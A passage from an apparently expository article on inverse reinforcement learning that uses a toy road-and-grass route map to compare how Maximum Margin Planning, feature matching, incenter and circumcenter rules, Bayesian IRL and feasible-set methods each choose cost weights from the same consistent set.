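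The true weights $(1,5)$ fail the constraints because they put A ahead of D by only 2 and the loss requires 4. Doubled to $(2,10)$, they pass. Weights of $(1,\,2.1)$, which badly underestimate her dislike of grass, put A ahead of B by only 0.2, but they pass when multiplied by ten. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, notes that the margins mean nothing until something limits the size of the weights.

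The norm supplies that limit and, in doing so, determines the direction. The three permitted vectors $(2,5)$, $(2,10)$ and $(10,21)$ have lengths of about 5.4, 10.2 and 23.3, so MMP ranks the first one best. Ratliff and colleagues describe this as a preference for a simple hypothesis, which is common and sensible in machine learning. But there is no particular reason to expect the walker's true weights to be the shortest vector that meets the required margins.

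MMP's choice of weights is unique because the squared norm is strictly convex. If two different weight vectors were both shortest, their average would also satisfy every constraint, since the constraints are linear. But the average would be shorter than either vector, because the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle, so neither vector could have been the shortest. Uniqueness makes MMP a well-posed optimisation problem, even though the demonstrations still fit a cone of weights.

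### How the loss sets the ratio

On this map, we can write down how the recovered ratio depends on the losses. The constraint from D gives $r=L_D/2$, and the constraint from B then gives $g=2r+L_B/2$. As long as the constraint from C is not binding,

$$\frac{g}{r}=2+\frac{L_B}{L_D}.$$

The 2 is the lower bound we get from the walker refusing B, and the rest comes from the engineer's loss function.

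Doubling all the losses gives $(4,10)$, which changes the scale but leaves the ratio at 2.5. The ratio does change when one loss changes relative to another. For example, if D's loss falls from 4 to 2, the answer becomes $(1,3)$. An engineer could easily make such a change, because Ratliff and colleagues found that a smoothed loss worked somewhat better than a plain count of cells. Their smoothed loss rises gradually from 0 on the expert's path to 1 further away, so nearly correct paths need only a small margin. If D's extra cells run close beside A, each might count as half a cell, and the estimated dislike of grass would rise from 2.5 to 3 road cells with no new evidence about the walker.

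To recover the true ratio of 5, B's loss would have to be three times D's. With losses of 6 for B and 2 for D, MMP returns exactly $(1,5)$. Those losses equal the extra cost of B and D over A under the walker's true weights. On this map, an engineer would therefore need to know her weights already to write down the loss that recovers them.

### From constraints to an algorithm

The compact quadratic program is still at least as hard to solve as the planning problem written as a linear program, and specialised planners such as A* are usually much faster than that. Ratliff and colleagues therefore rewrote MMP so that a planner does most of the work. At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as the worst violation, so we can substitute it into the objective. With linear slack and $\beta_i=1$, this gives the hinge-loss form

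$$R(w)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(w\cdot F(\xi_i^E)-\min_{\xi\in\Xi_i}\{w\cdot F(\xi)-L_i(\xi)\}\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is never negative, because the expert's path is one of the candidates and has zero loss. It is also at least as large as the loss of $\hat\xi$, the path the planner would take with weights $w$. This is because the bracket is at least $w\cdot F(\xi^E)-w\cdot F(\hat\xi)+L(\hat\xi)$, and $w\cdot F(\xi^E)-w\cdot F(\hat\xi)$ is not negative, since $\hat\xi$ has the lowest cost. Reducing $R(w)$ therefore reduces an upper bound on the number of cells on the robot's route that are not on the expert's.

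$R(w)$ is convex but has kinks at the weights where the minimising path changes, so it has no gradient there. The subgradient method gets around this by using the slope of any one of the pieces that meet at the kink. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Subtract the loss of each cell from its current cost. This makes cells off the expert's path look cheaper than they are.
2. Run the planner on this loss-augmented map to get a path $\xi_i^*$ for each demonstration.
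3. Compute the subgradient $\;g_w=\lambda w+\frac1N\sum_i\big(F(\xi_i^E)-F(\xi_i^*)\big)$.
4. Replace $w$ with $w-\alpha g_w$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
5. If the weights break a restriction, such as being non-negative, move them back to the nearest weights that respect it.

The update raises the cost of features that appear more often in the planner's path than in the expert's, and lowers the cost of features that appear more often in the expert's. If a feature appears equally often in both paths, its cost changes only by the small shrinkage from $\lambda w$.

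On the four-route map, the algorithm starts with weights $(0,0)$, so every route has cost 0 and the loss-augmented costs are 0 for A, $-2$ for B, $-5$ for C and $-4$ for D. The planner picks C because it has the lowest loss-augmented cost. Subtracting C's feature counts from A's gives $(8,0)-(0,5)=(8,-5)$, and with a step size of 0.1 the new weights are $(-0.8,\,0.5)$. Projecting these onto non-negative weights gives $(0,\,0.5)$. The next steps, with a $\lambda$ small enough to ignore, are shown below.

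| Step | Weights before | Route picked | Weights after the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | C | (−0.8, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | D | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.5) |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.5) | C | (−0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 1) | D | (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |

After the second step, the weights are $(0.2,\,0.5)$. Route A costs 1.6 and the others cost 1.8, 2.5 and 2, so a robot with an ordinary planner would already take A, the walker's route. The weights also have the same ratio as the final answer, $(2,5)$, but the gaps in cost between A and the other routes are only a tenth as large. The loss-augmented planner therefore still picks C, and the algorithm continues.

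At $(2,5)$, the loss-augmented costs of A, B and D are all 16, so the planner can no longer find a path with a lower loss-augmented cost than the expert's. Without the term $\lambda w$, the algorithm could stop at any weights with this property, and the result would depend on the step size and the starting point. The term shrinks the weights, so the algorithm continues towards the shortest weight vector with this property.

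Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a small enough constant step size, the weights quickly approach a region around the minimum but may then keep moving within it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the iteration number, the weights converge to the minimum, but more slowly. Two runs that stop early can therefore return different weights even though the problem has only one solution.

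### What slack and the norm penalty change

The solution $(2,5)$ assumes that MMP meets every margin in full. With slack, MMP can violate a margin to get a shorter weight vector, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. For one demonstration with linear slack, $\beta=1$ and no sign constraint, we can solve the map exactly for any $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | Weights (road, grass) | Grass-to-road ratio | Lowest-cost route |
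|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2, 5) | 2.5 | A |
| 0.25 | (1.2, 2.6) | 2.17 | A |
| 1 | (0.32, 0.84) | 2.63 | A |
| 3 | (0.053, 0.307) | 5.75 | A |
| 10 | (−0.04, 0.12) | negative | D |
| 200 | (−0.04, 0.025) | negative | D |

Up to a $\lambda$ of about 0.118, the penalty on slack is high enough that the solution uses none and stays at $(2,5)$. As $\lambda$ increases from there to 5, the ratio first falls and then rises without limit, passing its true value of 5 near $\lambda=2.7$. The robot takes route A throughout. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues recommend choosing parameters like $\lambda$ by their performance on held-out data, for example by cross-validation. That is good advice for predicting routes, but on maps like this one such a test couldn't distinguish a $\lambda$ of 0.25 from a $\lambda$ of 3.

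When $\lambda$ exceeds 5, the road weight turns negative and route D has a lower cost than A, so the robot no longer copies the walker. Above 105, the penalty on the weight vector's length is so strong that only the constraint from C, the route with the largest loss, affects the solution. The weights are then $(-8,5)/\lambda$, a scaled-down version of the subgradient algorithm's first correction. Requiring nonnegative weights would only partly fix this. For large $\lambda$, it would give $(0,\,5/\lambda)$, under which road has zero cost and A ties with D.

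Slack can also allow MMP to return the zero cost function again. Suppose the park has a second road with eight road cells of its own. Its feature counts are $(8,0)$, the same as route A's, but its loss is 8 because it shares no cell with A. No weights can make it cost more than A, so the slack must be at least 8. The other routes share this slack and their losses are all below 8, so their margins are satisfied even with weights of $(0,0)$, and MMP returns zero. At the algorithm's first step, the planner picks the second road, the difference in feature counts is zero, and so the weights never change.

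More demonstrations can help, since each has its own slack and a second one might not share its feature counts with another path. A feature that distinguishes the two roads would remove the exact tie. But a hard margin rules out all-zero weights only when some weights can satisfy it, and on a large map with few features, many paths may have the same feature counts, so there may be no such weights.

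If no weights can explain one demonstration, trying to fit it can also distort how the learner fits the others. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, considers a person who gives an obstacle a much wider berth than the planner would. If all the ground there has the same features, a shorter path around the obstacle has a lower total cost, whatever positive cost the ground is given. Each update therefore lowers the cost of that ground. If the ground is grass, its cost can fall too low to explain another demonstration in which the person avoided grass. Someone using the learned costs to infer the person's preferences could then mistake carelessness on one trip for a general liking for grass. The paper reports that comparing normalised feature counts instead of raw totals reduces this effect, because the update then vanishes when the two paths differ only in length.

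### When MMP gives the centre of the cone

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues connect MMP to a geometric way of choosing from the cone. They define the incenter as the weight vector that is furthest, in angle, from the nearest boundary of the cone. They show that, if the cone has an interior, one can find it by solving

$$\min_w \|w\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot F(\xi_i^E)+\|F(\xi)-F(\xi_i^E)\|\le w\cdot F(\xi)\quad\text{for all }\xi\in\Xi_i\text{ and all }i.$$

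The incenter program is MMP without slack, with the distance between feature counts as the loss. A generalised version allows other norms, other losses and restrictions on the weights. It becomes MMP when it uses the ordinary norm, slack variables and a loss that counts differing cells. MMP is therefore a generalised incenter program, but it doesn't necessarily return the incenter.

Each margin constraint moves one boundary of the cone inwards by $L(\xi)/\|F(\xi)-F(\xi^E)\|$. If the loss is the distance $\|F(\xi)-F(\xi^E)\|$, every boundary moves by 1, so the shortest vector that satisfies the constraints lies at equal angles from the nearest boundaries. If the loss is a count of cells, the boundaries move by different amounts. On our map, the boundary from D moves by $4/2=2$, and the one from B moves by only $2/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.45$. The shortest vector is then $(2,5)$, which lies less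 than 5 degrees from B's boundary and about 22 degrees from the vertical axis.

The angular centre of the wedge is $(1,\,4.24)$, about 13 degrees from each edge. The formula for the ratio also gives $2+\sqrt{20}/2\approx4.24$. This ratio is much closer to the true one than 2.5 is, but only because this walker strongly dislikes grass. If her true ratio had been 2.5, she would have taken the same route, MMP would have been exactly right, and the incenter would have overestimated her dislike by about 70 per cent.

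A better argument for the incenter is its robustness. Each boundary comes from a recorded choice, so an error in the record can move it. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the incenter tolerates the largest such shift before a recorded choice stops being optimal. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) uses the same margin to prevent ties. In its three-feature example, the weights $(1,0,0)$ fit the expert's choices but leave one of them tied with another action. The incenter constraints rule out these weights and allow others, such as $(2,-2,6)$, under which the expert's action is the only optimal one in each situation. Both properties help the learned cost reproduce the expert's choices, but neither brings the learned weights closer to the expert's when the cone is wide.

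The centre also depends on the units we use to measure the features. If we count grass in half-cells, route B has four units of grass instead of two, and its distance from A rises from 4.47 to 5.66. The incenter becomes $(1,\,2.41)$ per half-cell, which is $(1,\,4.83)$ in the original units. The walker, the map and the route are unchanged, but the estimate of her dislike of grass has risen by 14 per cent. It changes because the angles between weight vectors depend on how much grass we count as one unit.

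The MMP solution without slack stays at $(2,5)$ when converted back to whole cells, because two tight constraints fix it and changing the units alters neither the cost of a route nor its loss. This is specific to the example, and the solution depends on the units once minimising the norm involves trading one weight against another. With slack and $\lambda=1$, the ratio was 2.63 with grass measured in whole cells. With grass measured in half-cells, the weights are $(0.95,\,1.05)$, which gives a ratio of 2.21 when converted back to whole cells. The ratio falls because the norm penalises the cost of grass less when each half-cell needs only half the weight of a whole cell to give the same total cost.

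In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that linear MMP shares this sensitivity to feature scale with other margin-based methods. A feature whose values range ten times as widely as another's needs only a tenth of the weight to change costs by the same amount, so it tends to dominate the solution. Recording slope in degrees instead of radians could therefore change the preferences inferred from the same driver.

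### Adding prior knowledge

Engineers often know something about the terrain before they see a demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues suggest several ways to include this knowledge, each of which replaces part of the arbitrary choice of cost function with a deliberate one.

The first is to replace $\|w\|^2$ with $\|w-w_0\|^2$, where $w_0$ is a prior estimate of the weights. MMP then returns the permitted vector closest to $w_0$ instead of the one closest to zero. If the engineer guesses $w_0=(2,10)$, MMP returns it unchanged because it already meets every margin. The ratio is now correct, but it came from the engineer's guess and is only consistent with the demonstration, not determined by it.

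The scale of the guess matters too. Suppose the engineer guesses the true weights as we first wrote them, $(1,5)$. These weights fall short of the margin against D, so the estimate becomes the nearest permitted vector, $(2,5)$. The ratio of the second weight to the first is then 2.5 instead of 5, even though the guess was correct. Because the size of the losses determines how large the weights must be, the engineer would have to scale the guess to match the losses or have the program optimize the scale as well.

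A second method restricts the weights, most basically by constraining their signs. Planners such as A* need strictly positive costs, since a path could keep lowering its total cost by repeating a loop that contains a step with negative cost. If negative weights are the only problem, the projection sets them to zero. To keep the cost of every step above some positive number, the algorithm can repeatedly correct the worst violation. These constraints can exclude bad answers such as the negative road weights above, but they don't affect $(2,5)$.

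An engineer can also require one kind of ground to cost at least some multiple of another. The example in the 2006 paper is a minimum ratio of two, which the walker's refusal of B already implies on our map. But if the engineer requires grass to cost at least four times as much as road, the answer becomes $(2,8)$, with a ratio of exactly 4. Any required ratio above 2.5 appears unchanged in the answer, because minimising the norm lowers the grass weight until it meets the restriction. A reader who saw only the learned weights might think the ratio of 4 was learned from the walker, when the engineer had set it.

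The loss can also encode prior knowledge. An engineer who thinks grass is dangerous can give each grass cell off the expert's path a loss of 3 instead of 1. The losses of B and C rise to 6 and 15, and MMP returns $(2,7)$. The larger margin forces the learner to keep well away from grass, which may be what a robot needs. However, the engineer's caution has raised the ratio to 3.5.

*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) also uses prior beliefs about the cost vector to choose among the costs that fit the expert's behaviour. As is usual in IRL, it assumes that the expert is optimal for some true cost function, an assumption that MMP does not need.

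### Imitation as the stated aim

Ratliff and colleagues presented MMP as a way to mimic an expert's behaviour, not to discover what the expert values. In their 2006 paper, they distinguish it from IRL on this ground and describe it as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". The learner uses the MDP to produce coherent paths, whether or not the expert's mind works like a planner.

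"Maximum Margin Planning" compares the difference between Abbeel and Ng's method and MMP to the difference between generative and discriminative learning. A generative method models how the data came about, while a discriminative one only tries to predict the right output. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature counts, which requires that the learner can come close to those counts, and MMP requires less. MMP also takes demonstrations from many maps with different starts and goals, because its purpose is to find one set of weights that a planner can use on a new map.

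In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) gives another reason for this position besides the ambiguity of rewards. He argues that it is unreasonable to believe a teacher is truly an optimal controller for some simple MDP. He therefore separates two measures of success, the learner's performance under the teacher's unknown reward and its agreement with the teacher's actions, and places MMP under the second. He adds that the two are closely tied, since methods like MMP can also provide guarantees about performance under the teacher's reward, if the teacher has one.

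Judged by agreement with the walker's route, $(2,5)$ succeeds completely on the four-route map, since the planner takes that route and has zero loss. The theory in the 2006 paper also judges the learner by agreement with the expert's path. In its online setting, the learner plans a path on each new map, sees the expert's path and then updates its weights. Suppose the features are bounded and some weight vector $w^*$ would have met every margin on all $n$ maps. With a suitable $\lambda$, the learner's total loss then grows no faster than a constant times $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so its average loss per map falls towards zero. This $w^*$ need not be the expert's own weight vector, and the bound has no term for the distance between the expert's weights and the learner's.

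## Other rules for choosing from the same set

On the four-route map, MMP gives a grass-to-road ratio of 2.5 when the walker chooses route A. This ratio depends on the loss and the norm as well as her choice, so another rule can select a different ratio from the same cone.

### Ng and Russell's linear programs

To separate the expert's policy from the alternatives, Ng and Russell used linear programs. The one for an observer who knows the whole policy measures, in each state, how much better the expert's action is than the next-best one. It then looks for the reward that makes the sum of these gaps as large as possible. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the program in full. In the notation of the tabular condition, it is

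$$\max_R\;\sum_s\,\min_{a\neq\pi(s)}\Big[(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\Big]_s-\lambda\|R\|_1$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0\ \text{ for all } a,\qquad |R_s|\le R_{\max}\ \text{ for all } s.$$

The first constraint keeps $R$ in the consistent set. The second stops the program from increasing the gaps without limit by scaling up $R$. The user can set $R_{\max}$ to any positive number.

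The term $\lambda\|R\|_1$ penalises the sum of the absolute rewards. Ng and Russell included it because they considered smaller rewards simpler, according to Vaidyanath's summary of their paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This particular norm also favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient explains, which makes more sense for an expert who cares only about reaching one goal than for a walker who minds every patch of grass.

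We can apply the program to our map by assuming that the walker chooses among the four routes once, at the start, and by limiting both weights to between 0 and 1. The sum then has a single term, the gap between A and the next-cheapest route. Route B costs $2g-4r$ more than A, route C $5g-8r$ more, and route D $2r$ more. Raising $g$ never narrows a gap, so $g=1$. Raising $r$ widens the gap to D but narrows the gap to B, so the smallest gap is largest when these two are equal, at $r=1/3$. The program therefore returns $(1/3,\,1)$, a ratio of 3.

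At $(1/3,\,1)$ the smallest gap is $2/3$ and the weights add up to $4/3$, so the ratio of gap to total weight is 0.5. No other weights give a higher ratio. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the answer is $(1/3,\,1)$, and if it is above 0.5, the answer is $(0,0)$. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and suggest setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest non-trivial reward. They also warn that the program can return zero because no single reward makes all of an animal's actions optimal, which may happen when the animal pursues one subgoal after another. In that case, they propose splitting the record where the subgoal changes and fitting a separate reward to each piece.

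Ng and Russell's program for recorded trajectories compares the expert with a growing list of other policies and adds up the gaps to all of them. With B, C and D on the list, the sum is $7g-10r$, which is largest at $(0,1)$. Road then has zero cost, and A ties with D. Lowering $r$ from $1/3$ to 0 shrinks the gap to D by $2/3$ but widens the gaps to B and C by $4/3$ and $8/3$, so the sum increases even though A no longer beats its closest competitor. If the weights could go down to $-1$, the answer would be $(-1,1)$, under which D beats A, even though the program counts a negative gap double, as Vaidyanath notes.

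The table compares these answers with those from the previous section. Its last column adds the shortcut from earlier, which has four road cells and one grass cell. Anyone whose ratio is below 4 takes this shortcut.

| Rule | Weights (road, grass) | Grass-to-road ratio | Best of the four routes | Best route with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | (1, 5) | 5 | A | A |
| Largest sum of gaps | (0, 1) | infinite | A or D | A or D |
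| Largest smallest gap | (1/3, 1) | 3 | A | Shortcut |
| MMP without slack | (2, 5) | 2.5 | A | Shortcut |
| MMP with slack, $\lambda=1$ | (0.32, 0.84) | 2.63 | A | Shortcut |
| Centre of the cone | (1, 4.24) | 4.24 | A | A |

The difference between 3 and MMP's 2.5 comes entirely from the loss. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a version of maximum-margin IRL in which the expert's action must beat every alternative by the same margin of 1, with slack. On our map, the shortest vector that meets this margin is $(0.5,\,1.5)$, which again has a ratio of 3.

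### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance, not to recover the expert's reward. They remark that they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write down a reward function for driving well. Their algorithm, written here with costs, needs only the expert's average feature counts, $F_E$:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
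3. If $t$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 applies the smallest-gap rule again, but limits the length of the vector and uses only a partial list of competitors. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points, with the expert in one group and the learner's policies in the other.

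Suppose the algorithm starts with route B on our map. The weights that best separate A from B are $(-0.89,\,0.45)$, which make road desirable, so the planner picks D, the route with the most road. The weights that best separate A from both B and D are $(0.32,\,0.95)$, and with these the planner picks A. The learner's feature counts now equal the expert's, so $t$ is zero and the algorithm stops. Its last weights have a ratio of 3. A run that starts with C can stop at a ratio of 2 if the planner breaks a tie between A and B in favour of A. Once A is on the list, every weight vector in the wedge with length at most 1 solves step 2 equally well.

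The performance guarantee doesn't depend on which of these vectors comes out. If a policy $\pi$ has feature counts within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then for every $w$ of length at most 1,

$$|w\cdot F(\pi)-w\cdot F_E|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|F(\pi)-F_E\|\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The proof starts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which extends the earlier argument about equal counts to counts that are only close. If the weight vector has bounded length, a small difference in counts can produce only a small difference in cost. The proof does not require the algorithm to find the expert's own weights, and Abbeel and Ng do not claim that the algorithm finds them.

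The demand for data is moderate. They show that

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

recorded trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$, where $k$ is the number of features. For two features, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=1$ and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 1,750 walks, however many cells the map has. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

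The walker's route lies at a corner of the quadrilateral of routes, so a single optimal policy can match it. But the earlier route with five road cells and two grass cells is not optimal under any non-zero weights, so the planner will never return it, even if the demonstrator takes it. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can inspect the policies the algorithm found and pick an acceptable one, since at least one of them is nearly as good as the expert's under the true reward. Or the learner can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start of each trip, so that its average counts match the expert's.

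Ratliff and colleagues object that infinitely many mixtures can match the same counts and that they can behave very differently. Here are two that average five road cells and two grass cells:

| Mixture | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |

The first mixture never takes A, the second never takes B, and neither takes the route the demonstrator took. If she cares only about the totals of road and grass, she should be indifferent between the two mixtures, and the guarantee holds. But if the engineer has left out something she cares about, such as a steep slope on route C, the second mixture exposes her to it twice as often as the first, and matching the two recorded features gives no protection. Ratliff and colleagues add that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with exactly the demonstrated counts, so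 a designer would usually end up with a mixture. Maximum entropy methods later removed this ambiguity by selecting one stochastic policy.

### The circumcenter and worst-case regret

Another rule is to choose the weights with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra cost, measured with the true weights $w^*$, of acting on the learned weights $w$. Besbes and colleagues (2023), as described by Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, show that this rule selects the circumcenter of the consistent set, which is the vector whose largest angle to any vector in the set is as small as possible.

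A short calculation shows why angles matter. Let $\Delta$ be the feature counts of the route that is best under $w$ minus those of the route that is best under $w^*$. Then $w\cdot\Delta\le 0$, and if the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $w^*$ is at most 90 degrees, the regret satisfies

$$w^*\cdot\Delta\;\le\;\|w^*\|\,\|\Delta\|\,\sin\theta .$$

Any weights inside the wedge have zero regret on the four-route map, because they all lead to A, so the bound matters only on new maps. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1. Every candidate for it is within 13.3 degrees of the centre of the wedge, so choosing the centre gives a regret of at most 0.23 times the length of $\Delta$. The furthest candidate from MMP's $(2,5)$ is 21.8 degrees away, which raises the bound to 0.37 times the length of $\Delta$.

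A wedge in two dimensions has only one bisector, so on our map the circumcenter is the same vector as the incenter, $(1,\,4.24)$. With three or more features they can differ, because the incenter is the vector furthest from the cone's sides, while the circumcenter depends on the cone's most distant corners. If a narrow cone's cross-section is an obtuse triangle, the circumcenter lies on the triangle's longest side, where one of the expert's choices ties with an alternative. If a cone has an interior, its incenter is always strictly inside it. Engineers have a reason to prefer the circumcenter if they fear that the true weights are the least convenient ones in the set, and the incenter if they fear errors in the record.

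The circumcenter is also much harder to compute. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the vector in the cone furthest from a given $w$ means maximising a quadratic function over a polytope, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time). The distance to the nearest side is easy to compute by checking the sides one by one, but checking every corner can take far longer because there can be vastly more corners than sides. With 41 features, a cone whose cross-section is a 40-dimensional cube has 80 sides and about a trillion corners. The circumcenter also has no obvious counterpart when the record is inconsistent, so that no non-zero weights fit it.

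### A probability for every cost function

A Bayesian observer can keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one weight vector. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) compute this distribution from prior knowledge and the expert's actions. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a weight vector is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed behaviour given that vector.

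If the road weight is 1 and the grass weight is $g$, a walker who always takes the lowest-cost route chooses A with probability 1 when $g$ is above 2 and probability 0 when it is below 2. Seeing her choose A therefore rules out values of $g$ below 2 but leaves the relative probabilities of the values above 2 unchanged. If the observer initially thought $g = 3$ was twice as likely as $g = 5$, he still thinks so however often she repeats the walk.

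Suppose one observer starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 10. His posterior is uniform between 2 and 10, with a mean of 6. Another observer thinks most people hardly mind grass, so she starts with an exponential prior with a mean of 1. Her posterior mean is 3. With linear costs, a path's expected cost is the posterior mean of the weights multiplied by the path's feature counts, so a robot that minimises expected cost behaves as if the posterior mean were the true weights. Although both observers applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence, the first observer's robot stays on A once the shortcut opens, while the second observer's robot cuts across the grass.

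No prior is neutral, so the choice of prior affects the result. With a prior that is uniform over angles between the two axes, rather than over ratios, the posterior median is 4.24, compared with 6 for the first observer. A prior can also exclude the true ratio. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the posterior covers every reward compatible with the demonstrations only if the prior gives each of those rewards some probability. For example, an observer who was certain that nobody's ratio exceeds 4 could never learn this walker's ratio, which is above 4.

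Bayesian methods usually allow for mistakes too, by making lower-cost choices more probable instead of certain. An observed choice then makes some cost functions less likely instead of ruling them out, but it adds little information about which one is right. If the probability of each route is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, a walker with a ratio of 3 takes A on 78.6 per cent of her walks. This rises to 87.9 per cent with a ratio of 5 and 88.1 per cent with a ratio of 100, so one walk gives almost no evidence for distinguishing a ratio of 5 from a ratio of 100.

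Bayesian IRL shows the range of plausible rewards, which a single answer hides. An economist who reads that the ratio is probably between 2 and 10 is less likely to be misled than one who reads 2.5. The method requires a lot of computation, since the observer must work out the expert's best behaviour for a great many candidate rewards. The *Primer* described Bayesian IRL as hard to scale and, as of 2022, demonstrated only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs.

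### Returning the whole set

Feasible-set methods drop the prior as well and report the whole consistent set. For our walker, they would report that grass is at least twice as bad as road. Every weight vector in the set implies that she should refuse a path across one grass cell that saves her one road cell. If the path saves four road cells, as the shortcut does, some vectors in the set favour taking it and others favour refusing it, so an observer who keeps the whole set knows that it doesn't determine her choice.

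*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* extends this to people who make mistakes. For each demonstrator, the observer specifies an upper bound on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps the rewards under which the shortfall stays within that bound. The observer then intersects the sets for all demonstrators, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it.

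Our map shows how much an observer can learn from careless people. If we scale the weights to sum to 1, the true ones are $(1/6,\,5/6)$. Two walkers have these weights, but one carelessly takes B, which costs 1 more than A, and the other takes D, which costs $1/3$ more than A. In this example, the observer knows both extra costs and never sees anyone take A.

- D always costs $2r$ more than A, so $2r\le 1/3$ and the road weight is at most $1/6$. This makes A the cheapest route.
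- B then costs $2g-4r$ more than the cheapest route, so $2g-4r\le 1$. Since $g=1-r$, the road weight is at least $1/6$.

Only the true weights remain, because the walker who took B supplied the upper limit on the dislike of grass that the original, careful walker could not. The paper credits Poiani and colleagues (2024) with the related result that data from suboptimal experts shrink the set left by an optimal one. Its own theorems show that the optimal expert can be unnecessary if the suboptimal experts' behaviour is varied enough.

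The shortfalls of 1 and $1/3$, however, are calculated from the true weights. With looser bounds of 1.5 and 0.5, the ratio can be anything from 3 to 11. If the bound on B is slightly too strict, at 0.9 instead of 1, and the bound on D is exact, no weights fit. The paper lists the need for these bounds as a limitation. When the bounds are unknown, it suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

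A robot still needs one cost function to plan with, so the paper selects one from the set. It takes a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and chooses the reward in the set that maximises the average demonstrator's advantage over that baseline. If there is no natural baseline, a policy that acts at random can be used. In our example with the looser bounds, a baseline that picks one of the four routes at random leads to a ratio of 11, the far end of the range. The ratio is at an end because a linear objective on a line segment is always largest at an end, unless it is constant. For the careful walker alone, the rule gives $(0,1)$ again, since her advantage over a random walker is the sum of the gaps divided by four. The paper also proposes constraints that require untried actions to be strictly worse, which would push the answer away from such ties.

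In a test on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy baseline, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The truly optimal policy thus became nearly optimal under the learned reward, as it would also be under the true reward and many others.

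The average of the set, or its centroid, is a less extreme choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), whom the paper cites for a related idea, derive formulas for such centroids. On our map, the average depends on how we limit the scale of the weights. For the careful walker, it has a ratio of 5, the true value, if the weights must sum to 1, but a ratio of 4 if the larger weight must equal 1.

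## What theorems say can be recovered

All the rules described so far select from the same consistent set, and the walker's choices show only that her weights are somewhere in that set. To get closer to her weights, an observer needs data that shrink the set. Several theorems establish how far unlimited data of a given kind can shrink it. They do this by listing the changes to a cost function that leave the data exactly the same.

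### Costs that cancel along a path

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell analysed the potential shaping mentioned earlier. They wanted to know which hints an engineer can add to a reward, to help an agent learn faster, without changing which behaviour is best. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the cost of every step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

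The formula is the same for rewards, since potentials can have either sign. Along a path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$, the added terms sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the start and the goal is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require terminal states to have a potential of zero. The shaping terms then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ on every path from the start to the goal. Without this requirement, shaping could change the best route when there is a discount. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a potential of 0 at the start and 1 at the goal, it would add 0.43 to a route of eight steps and 0.53 to a route of six.

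The four-route map has no discount. Suppose route B leaves the road after two cells and rejoins it two cells before the goal. Let the potential of each place be the lowest cost of any path from there to the goal under the walker's true weights, $(1,5)$.

| Step of route B | True cost | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Road | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
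| Grass | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Grass | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Road | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

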